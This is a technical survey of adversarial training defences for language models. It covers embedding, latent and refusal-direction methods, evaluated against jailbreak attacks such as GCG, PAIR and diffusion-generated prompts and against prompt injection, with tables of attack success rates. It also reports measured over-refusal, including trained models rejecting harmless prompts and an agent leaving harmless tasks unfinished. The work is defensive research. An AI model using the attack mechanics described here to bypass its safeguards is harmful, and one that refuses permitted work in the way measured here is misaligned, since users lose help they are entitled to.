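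Attacks are slow, so several studies use only 40 requests. Each request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error is about 8 points when the rate is near 50% and 5 points when it is near 10%. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is 40%.

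### CAT step by step

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, trains on text attacks. It keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes and updates the suffixes with GCG as the model changes. Updating one example takes five GCG steps, each testing 512 candidates, or about 2,570 passes through the model.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with a search over embeddings. One update of its first algorithm, CAT, works as follows.

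1. Draw a batch with seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. Each request comes with a harmful answer, and the refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Run ten steps of PGD on the request's embeddings, using the sign of the gradient, to make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Hold the perturbation fixed and compute the toward and away losses.
4. Compute the utility loss on the ordinary conversations.
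5. Update the model through LoRA.

The full loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(r\mid X+\delta^*) + \tfrac12\log p_\theta(h\mid X+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(u\mid X_u)$$

where *u* is the normal answer to an ordinary message *X*ᵤ. The radius ε is a fraction of the average token embedding's length. Xhonneux and colleagues give values from 0.05 to 0.1 in their main text, although their list of settings has 0.3 for two of the CAT models.

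The away loss has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in the harmful answer's probability *p* lowers log *p* by 2.3, however small *p* already is, so the loss can dominate training and produce a model that refuses everything. R2D2 instead uses −log(1 − *p*), which levels off as *p* approaches zero, so cutting *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by only 0.009. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version with embedding attacks and could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

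CAT uses cut-offs instead. When the toward loss falls below 0.5 or the away loss falls below −5, it shrinks that term's gradient to a thousandth of its size. (This follows the paper's description, but the printed formula shrinks the gradient above the cut-off.) The cut-offs resemble flooding, but they nearly remove the gradient rather than reversing it.

### CAPO

Their second algorithm, CAPO, builds the limit into the loss and needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts a method called identity preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another by a fixed margin. Let *p*₀ be the original model and define

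$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid X+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(h\mid X+\delta^*)} - \log\frac{p_0(r\mid X)}{p_0(h\mid X)}$$

The first term measures how strongly the new model prefers refusal under attack, and the second measures how strongly the original model preferred it without an attack. CAPO minimises

$$\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for *m* is 2. At that target, the model under attack favours refusal over the harmful answer *e*², or about 7.4, times as strongly as the original model did without an attack. Going past the target raises the loss, so training doesn't push *m* any higher. A smaller β sets a larger target, which made Gemma more robust but less capable.

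The perturbation applies only to the model being trained. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when they also attacked the original model, and they suggest that its probabilities without the attack are a better reference point.

### Results and cost

They tested both algorithms on small open models with several attacks, including GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The table gives success rates in percent over 40 HarmBench requests. It shows two values where the paper's chart disagrees with its text or results table.

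| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | GCG, CAPO | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 5 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 15 | 0 or 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 90 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 | 0 or 5 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 or 10 | 0 |

CAT also cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 42.5% to 5%, so training on shifted embeddings clearly transferred to an attack that adds real tokens. Transfer to PAIR was less reliable, because CAT made no difference on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. Training on one kind of text attack had the same weakness. Every GCG attack failed against the version of Zephyr trained with R2D2, but PAIR succeeded 40% or 60% of the time.

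CAPO did much better than CAT against PAIR, but the loss may not be the only reason. CAPO's batches contain only harmful requests, so the model trained on about 23,000 of them, counting repeats, compared with about 6,000 for CAT.

The perturbations themselves seem to matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO. Training with a single search step lowered it by 62.5 points, which fits the earlier finding that Fast Adversarial Training needs only one step on BERT.

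They also checked for gradient masking. An embedding attack with no limit on its size drove the loss on the harmful answer to zero for the CAT and CAPO models tested, so an attacker could still follow the gradients to a solution. Across versions of Gemma, resistance to embedding attacks correlated with resistance to GCG at *r* = 0.99. But the reported *p* value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four models, all from the same base model.

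The paper's headline figure, that the new training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2, counts forward and backward passes and applies to CAPO. The same count gives a ratio of about 708 for CAT. The advantage could be much smaller in hardware time. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards for R2D2 and under 7 hours on two for CAT, a tenfold difference, while the timings in Xhonneux and colleagues' paper give a ratio of over 1,000. Embedding attacks save computation by any of these measures, but how much depends heavily on the implementation.

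### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses it to defend against failures that developers have not identified, so the perturbations do not target a particular harmful answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) does target specific harmful answers. It runs PGD on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, using requests paired with harmless and harmful answers. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) argues that LAT reorganises how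 a model represents refusal internally instead of only changing its responses. But the method can be hard to reproduce. Dékány and colleagues found that at least one of their attacks succeeded for 40% of requests against the released LAT version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 67.5% against a version they trained with the public code.

### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, avoid searching for a perturbation. Chat models tend to represent harmful and harmless requests differently along one direction, which can be found by subtracting the average hidden vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Successful jailbreaks weaken this direction, and when Yu and colleagues restored it to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. Their method,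 ReFAT, therefore removes the direction from the hidden vectors of some harmful requests during training, using the same kind of projection as PuRe, and trains the model to refuse without it. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 requests of each kind, so it needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning but no extra backward passes.

On Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded 69.7% of the time with no defence, 45.7% with CAT and 21.8% with ReFAT. For GCG, the rates were 63.5%, 19.9% and 16.6%. On Llama 3 8B, CAT did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG (11.8% vs. 13.3%) but worse against PAIR (16.1% vs. 11.5%). Some of the remaining failures involved prompts that led the model to answer in another language or in slang, unlike the requests used to calculate the direction.

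Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They support this by comparing it with 99 random perturbations of the same size, which is an easy test to pass. Comparing it with PGD perturbations would be a harder test.

### Mixing text and embedding attacks

In half of MixAT's training batches, a language model rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and PGD then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. The other half use the original request, as CAT does. Dékány and colleagues ran seven kinds of test on 40 requests, from asking directly to GCG and PAIR, and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. The table gives the percentage of requests broken.

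| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | – | – |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5 | 70 | 85 |
| Rewritten requests and CAT in separate batches | 22.5 | 37.5 | – |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5 | 15 | 5 |

Neither kind of training does well alone, and most of the gain comes from using both. Combining them in the same example adds a smaller gain of three requests out of 40 on Zephyr and five on Llama 3. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes. On Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests when the training attacks were prepared in advance on the original model, compared with 25% when training kept generating new ones.

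### Why would embedding perturbations stop text attacks?

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation using a model simple enough to solve.

Each prompt in this setting is a small regression problem with *N* examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and a query *x*, whose *y* the model has to predict. Every *y* equals *w*·*x* for a hidden vector *w* that changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer the rule from the examples. The model is a single attention layer without the softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix *W* that turns each *x* into *Wx*. In training, an adversary moves each embedded example by at most ε. In testing, the attacker instead moves the last *M* examples by at most ρ before the embedding, which stands in for an adversarial suffix.

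Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly, then prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of *W*, which measure how much *W* stretches inputs in different directions. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so for a given *W*, a larger ε lowers the limit on how much damage input attacks can do.

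If *W* has singular values 2 and 1, the fraction is 17/1 = 17 without adversarial training, 17/2 = 8.5 at ε = 1 and 17/17 = 1 at ε = 2. If both singular values are 1.5, the fraction is 2 without adversarial training and 1.7 at ε = 1. An embedding matrix that stretches all directions about equally therefore gives a smaller bound.

The result shows how training in one space can protect another, but unlike a chatbot, the model predicts numbers and never has to recognise a harmful request. The attacker can move inputs only a limited distance, whereas a real attacker can add a suffix of arbitrary tokens. The bound also keeps falling however large ε becomes. The paper's exact solution suggests that this happens because the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. A model that ignores its examples is hard to manipulate but useless, and the resulting error is hidden in the bound's constant.

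### A regulariser from the theory

The bound suggests adding a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT's loss:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σ̄ is their average. Fu and Wang call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. The table gives the average success rate in percent for GCG and PAIR.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT |
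|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Across the 36 combinations of model and attack, the attack success rate was lower for ER-CAT in 18, lower for CAT in 13, and tied in 5. Fu and Wang argue that ER-CAT better balances robustness with the quality of ordinary answers, because on Vicuna and Mistral, where it was less robust than CAT, its answers to ordinary questions were much better.

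This comparison does not isolate the effect of the regulariser, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone would be expected to make a model more helpful and less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral. Changing β from 0.2 to 1 produced no clear trend. An ER-CAT run with β = 0 would show how much the regulariser adds. The experiments also kept the radius ε at 0.05, so they did not test the theory's main prediction, that a larger radius gives more protection. Xhonneux and colleagues did find this with CAPO on Gemma.

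### The gap between training prompts and real attacks

CAT searches thoroughly around each training request but starts from only a small set of requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why robust models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Training minimises the worst-case loss around the prompts in a dataset, but safety depends on the worst-case loss around all the prompts people might write.

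Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, generates more starting points with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of writing only from left to right. Given a harmful answer, the model can propose prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model. They then ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They also removed CAT's cut-offs and its limit on the radius, so only the number of steps restricts the search, as in FreeLB++.

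They tested the models on 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries up to 1,000 random changes to spelling and capitalisation, and "diffusion" tries 1,024 prompts from the diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B in percent.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
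| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The last column also counts repeated direct requests, which succeeded at most 2% of the time against models trained with CAT, LAT, MixAT or DAT. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of behaviours after CAT, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT.

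DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. The other four attacks' success rates against MixAT add up to 10%, so together they broke at most 10% of the behaviours. Against DAT, GCG and PAIR each broke 8%, so together the four broke at least 8%. The tests did not include translated or past-tense requests, although failures on such requests motivated the work, so it is unclear how well DAT handles attacks unlike its training prompts.

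The weakness of the older defences is better established. For the version of Llama 3 trained with MixAT and GCG, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests in Dékány and colleagues' tests and on 77% in the tests discussed here. The two sets of tests used different benchmarks and judges, but most of the increase comes from one new attack. Its prompts are readable and often transfer between models, so an attacker would not need access to the target's weights.

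Both the number and the quality of the training prompts mattered. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time after training on one diffusion prompt per behaviour, and 22% after training on sixteen. When models equally willing to answer harmless questions were compared, the attack succeeded 61% of the time after training on the sixteen least effective prompts instead of the sixteen best.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the loss over the diffusion model's prompts differs from the loss over real prompts by at most 2*M*η, where *M* is the largest possible loss and η measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are from the real distribution. They do not estimate η, and without cut-offs the training loss has no fixed maximum, so the theorem gives no usable bound for their models.

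### Success rates in recent tests

Five studies, including *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), report results for CAT on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Success rates are in percent.

| Study | Requests | GCG, no defence | GCG, CAT | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 400 | 27.1 | 11.8 | 29.9 | 16.1 |
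| Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 47.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 | 39 | 4 | 30 | 13 |
| Fu and Wang (Llama 3.1) | 100 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 10.0 | 22.5 | – | – |

CAT lowers GCG's success rate in four of the five studies. In the fifth, by Zhang and colleagues, GCG succeeded on five more requests after CAT, a difference that could be chance. They also tested a released CAT version of Llama 3, on which GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time, so GCG's success rate can differ by 20 points between two models trained with the same method. CAT's effect on PAIR ranges from a large reduction to none, probably in part because PAIR's strength depends on which language model rewrites the requests and how many attempts it gets.

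CAPO has been harder to reproduce. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded 20% of the time against CAPO on Mistral 7B. Against Zhang and colleagues' retrained version, GCG succeeded 55% of the time and plain harmful requests succeeded 67.5% of the time. A model that answers most plain harmful requests has barely learned to refuse, so the retraining may have needed different settings.

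Zhang and colleagues' own method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the requests that the model handles worst. It replaces the average of the adversarial losses ℓᵢ with

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

WARDEN gives more weight to training examples with higher losses, and τ controls how much more. With τ = 1 and two losses of 1 and 3, the second example gets 88% of the weight, while a large τ brings back the ordinary average. WARDEN adjusts τ during training and leaves the embedding search unchanged. It was tested against direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts), but not PAIR or the diffusion attack. On Mistral 7B, adding WARDEN reduced the average success rate across the four from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Zephyr 7B, MixAT with WARDEN resisted all four.

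The chat models trained in these studies all date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well embedding training would protect the much larger models now in use.

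## What robustness costs in accuracy, helpfulness and compute

A chat model that refuses every message has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is of little use unless the model still handles ordinary inputs well. Robust training also takes more compute than plain fine-tuning, and versions that use less compute may protect less.

### The case for a trade-off

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits a classifier's robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary.

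Suppose one classifier misclassifies 5 of 100 reviews and an attacker can cause it to misclassify another 60, so its robust error is 65%. A second misclassifies 12, but the attacker can add only 20 more, so its robust error is 32%. Choosing the second classifier for its lower robust error means giving up 7 points of clean accuracy.

In principle, a model can be both accurate and robust. Replacing a word with a true synonym leaves the correct label unchanged, so a perfect classifier would make no errors on either the original or the altered text. The two goals conflict when a model relies on cues that predict the label well but that an attacker can change, and when it has too little data or capacity to learn better ones.

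The same paper introduced TRADES, a training method for image classifiers that makes the balance adjustable. It minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unstable predictions:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here *x*′ is a permitted alteration of *x*, and KL measures how far apart the two predictions are. A few PGD steps approximate the maximum. The weight β sets how strongly training favors stable predictions over low loss on clean inputs. Dong, Lin and colleagues' loss for fine-tuning BERT has the same two-part form.

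For example, take a two-class model in which a single word adds *w* to the score for the correct class, and an attacker can swap that word for a synonym that subtracts *w*. The clean loss, ln(1 + *e*^(−*w*)), falls as *w* grows, but the KL term, *w*(2*p* − 1), rises, where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct class. The table gives the *w* that minimises the total.

| β | Best *w* | Confidence in the correct class, original | After the swap |
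|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 52% | 48% |

With β = 0, *w* would grow without limit. If other words in an unaltered review lower the correct class's score by 1, the useful word outweighs them at *w* = 2.01 but not at *w* = 0.41, so the more stable model gets the review wrong.

The KL term compares the model's own predictions with each other, so it needs no labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) therefore adds unlabelled examples to the training data. The robust model is trained to match the predictions that a more accurate model, trained in the standard way, makes on these examples.

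### Why embedding perturbations seldom hurt text classifiers

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers by several points. In the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, embedding perturbations barely reduced BERT's clean accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Training | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 93.2 |
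| FreeLB | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| DNE (synonym hull) | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| ASCC (synonym hull) | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RanMASK (random masking) | 91.7 | 92.3 |

IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so the gains of about one point there are well outside sampling error, although each comes from a single training run.

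The most likely explanation is that a small perturbation moves a word into the gaps between the vocabulary's embeddings, where the model can become smoother without changing its answer for any real sentence. Images have no such gaps, and perturbing an image enough to matter can erase detail that the classifier needs. Perturbations also limit overfitting, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that FreeLB helped most on small datasets.

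Most of the methods that lose accuracy change or mix whole words. RanMASK shows the trade-off between accuracy and robustness most clearly. On AG News, raising the share of masked words from 5% to 90% lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7% and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 37.9%.

Embedding methods can also lower clean accuracy when the search takes too many steps, which may explain RoBERTa's collapse with FreeLB++ on AG News.

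### Measuring whether a chat model is still useful

No single number measures a chat model's clean accuracy, so researchers combine several tests. Knowledge tests such as MMLU and ARC use multiple-choice questions. Instruction-following tests such as AlpacaEval measure how often another language model rates the chat model's answers above reference answers. A third kind of test counts how often the chat model refuses harmless requests.

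Win rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Fu and Wang use answers from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference, use Llama 3 70B as the judge, and correct for answer length. The *SecPO* experiments use GPT-4o's answers as the reference and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and do not correct for length.

Knowledge tests can miss over-refusal completely, because many score the probability of each answer option and so give the model no opportunity to refuse. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) measured how much over-refusal these tests can miss. In the paper's method, the model answers an attacked request while a frozen copy is given the original request. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's at every point in the answer. A second loss term, the benign anchor, keeps the model's answers to harmless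 prompts close to those of the starting model.

After five rounds of this training, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B fell from 100% to 14%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%, but compliance on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, fell from 84.0% to 31.2%. The model refused 68% of prompts that used a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, compared with 8% before training. One reply described terminating a Python process as inappropriate but still included the commands for doing so.

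The damage was worse without the anchor. After one round on Llama 3 8B, the model complied with 75.6% of XSTest prompts with the anchor and none without it. Three rounds of training directly on written refusals produced a model that no attack could break on the training requests, but it complied with only 3.6% of XSTest prompts, nearly as few as a model that refuses everything.

An agent that refuses too often leaves harmless tasks unfinished. *SecPO* reports that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the 60 harmless tasks in AgentDyn, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. It attributes much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals.

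### Reweighting the hardest examples

WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues' reweighting method, is information-theoretic because it uses a KL radius to limit how far the weights on the adversarial examples can move from equal. With two examples and a radius of 0.1, the harder one can receive at most about 72% of the weight. One version learns the sharpness setting τ during training, and another solves for the best τ in each batch.

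The attack figures below average direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The harmless figures come from 40 simple questions. All are percentages.

| Model and base method | Attacks, no reweighting | Attacks, learned τ | Attacks, solved τ | Harmless answered, no reweighting | Harmless answered, learned τ | Harmless answered, solved τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
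| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

On Mistral, reweighting halves attack success with almost no downside. On Zephyr, a similar proportional reduction leaves the model failing more than half of very easy questions. Llama 3 trained with the learned version of CAT resisted GCG on nine more of 40 requests but answered 14 fewer of the 40 harmless questions.

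MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points in every row, so they can't be used to detect either failure. Averaging the four utility tests also makes the failures look smaller. Zephyr's score on harmless questions fell by 50 points, but its mean across the four tests fell by about 14.

CAPO trains on no ordinary conversations that could offset the extra weight on hard attacks, which may explain Zephyr's over-refusal. Mistral did not over-refuse with the same base method, so the effect also depends on the model. The 40 questions are a lenient test that could miss milder over-refusal, since all four undefended models answered every one.

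### Cutting the cost of the search

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to reduce the compute needed for latent adversarial training (LAT) of classifiers built on language models.

The first is to freeze the whole network and train only a small correction to the hidden vector **h** at one layer:

$$\mathbf h \leftarrow \mathbf h + R^\top(W\mathbf h+\mathbf b-R\mathbf h)$$

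*R* defines 64 directions, and the correction replaces the vector's coordinates along them with learned values, *W***h** + **b**. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction has about 520,000 trained parameters, equal to 0.0066% of the model's parameter count.

That alone saves less computing than it might seem, because the eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of LAT's work. The second change therefore runs the search on a smaller copy of the network. He and colleagues score each neuron in the feed-forward layers by multiplying its activation by its gradient, remove the lowest-scoring quarter, and apply the perturbations found on this smaller copy to the full model. On Pythia 1.4B, removing a quarter raised GCG's attack success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, because the perturbations no longer worked well on the full network.

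The table gives results on IMDB. Computation is in trillions of operations per training step, and the attack figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Training | Computation | GCG | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAT | 167.0 | 2 | 0 |
| | CAT | 184.5 | 8 | 1 |
| | Low-rank | 139.8 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAT | 66.4 | 10 | 6 |
| | CAT | 75.9 | 35 | 3 |
| | Low-rank | 39.2 | 26 | 38 |
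| Pythia 1.4B | LAT | 28.6 | 14 | 1 |
| | CAT | 32.2 | 19 | 4 |
| | Low-rank | 19.6 | 33 | 14 |

The low-rank method needs 29.6% less computation than LAT on average, but only 16% less on the largest model. It also cuts peak memory use by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to someone with a single graphics card. However, GCG succeeds more often against the low-rank method than against LAT on all three models. The low-rank method did better on spam detection with Pythia, where GCG succeeded 8% of the time against it and 29% of the time against LAT.

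Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98% with the low-rank method. These figures probably come from the 100 attacked texts, because the undefended Qwen model's accuracy is 100% in the same results but 96.5% on the full validation set. They are too coarse to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points. He et al. did not test the method on chat models, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

### Fixed text attacks against embedding attacks

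*SecPO* directly tests embedding attacks as a defence against prompt injection. The baseline is Llama 3.1 8B trained on fixed text attacks. Each training example has a user's task and data to process, with another instruction planted at the start or end of the data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's task over the answer to the planted instruction.

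The embedding versions add ten free vectors to the planted text. The vectors start as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and", and an optimiser moves them for five or ten steps to make the wrong answer more likely. The model then trains on the result with the same DPO loss. The researchers tried three positions for the vectors. They tested the models on 9,160 examples with six injection templates each, and counted an attack as successful if any of the six worked. Results are given as percentages.

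| Training | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K (school maths) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 23.7 |
| Fixed text attacks | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| Vectors at random positions | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 |
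| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 |

None of the six embedding versions beats the fixed attacks on this test, and all of them lower the AlpacaEval score by at least 4 points. Using ten steps protects better than using five but does more harm. The two closest versions, at 2.2%, lose between 8 and 21 points on MMLU-Pro.

Comparisons should therefore include fixed-attack fine-tuning. It needs no search during training, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it performs better. But the 1.8% was measured on attacks that closely resemble the training examples, and the defence fails almost completely against attackers that adapt to the model. Among these attackers, Genetic and TAP each refine up to 800 injections per example, and PISmith trains a language model to write them.

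| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed attacks | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, DPO | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| New attacks during training, DPO | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| New attacks during training, SecPO loss | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

The ranking of the first two models on fixed attacks reverses on all three adaptive attacks, so a gap between 1.8% and 2.2% on the fixed test doesn't show which model an adaptive attacker would find harder to break. The researchers report no adaptive attacks on the embedding-trained models, so it is unknown whether those models would have done better or worse.

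The result also doesn't transfer directly to CAT. Unlike CAT, these experiments inserted new vectors instead of shifting existing tokens, and they had no stated radius or separate utility loss. They covered one model and one set of training choices, and tested planted instructions rather than harmful user requests.

Part of the gain in the last row comes from a change to DPO. DPO measures progress relative to the undefended model's preferences on the attacked input, where that model is already fooled. SecPO uses its preferences on the clean input instead:

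$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the clean input, *x*′ the injected one, *y*_w the right answer, *y*_l the attacker's answer, *p*₀ the undefended model and σ the logistic function. Suppose the undefended model gives the right answer a log-probability 40 higher than the attacker's on clean input, but 20 lower on injected input. The model in training gives the right answer a log-probability 10 higher on injected input. With β = 0.1, DPO computes a margin of 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3 and gives the example a gradient weight of only 0.05, as if the model had nearly learned it. SecPO uses the clean-input difference of 40 instead, so its margin is 0.1 × (10 − 40) = −3 and its weight is 0.95.

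Generating new attacks takes a lot of compute. Each of the 19,157 training examples went through 240 attempts, and training took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics cards. The researchers reused the finished attacks to train Qwen3.6 27B, a model over three times as large, in 7 hours on eight cards. The Genetic attack succeeded against this model 13.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% after training on the same strong attacks with ordinary DPO and 93.7% after training on the original weak attacks with DPO. A fixed training set can therefore protect a model well if its attacks are strong enough and the loss is effective at training on them.

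### Reading a robustness–utility plot

Two methods are easier to compare on a plot than by one combined score. The plot has attack success on one axis and a measure of usefulness on the other, with a point for each trained model. One model is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. If each is better on one axis, the choice depends on how much over-refusal or lost accuracy the user can accept.

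Akhondzadeh and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 14B show that the choice of usefulness measure can change the conclusion. DAT is Hu and colleagues' method of training on prompts from a diffusion model. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Broken by any of five attacks | MMLU | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| DAT | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
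| DAT, then self-distillation | 1 | 75.5 | 35.2 |

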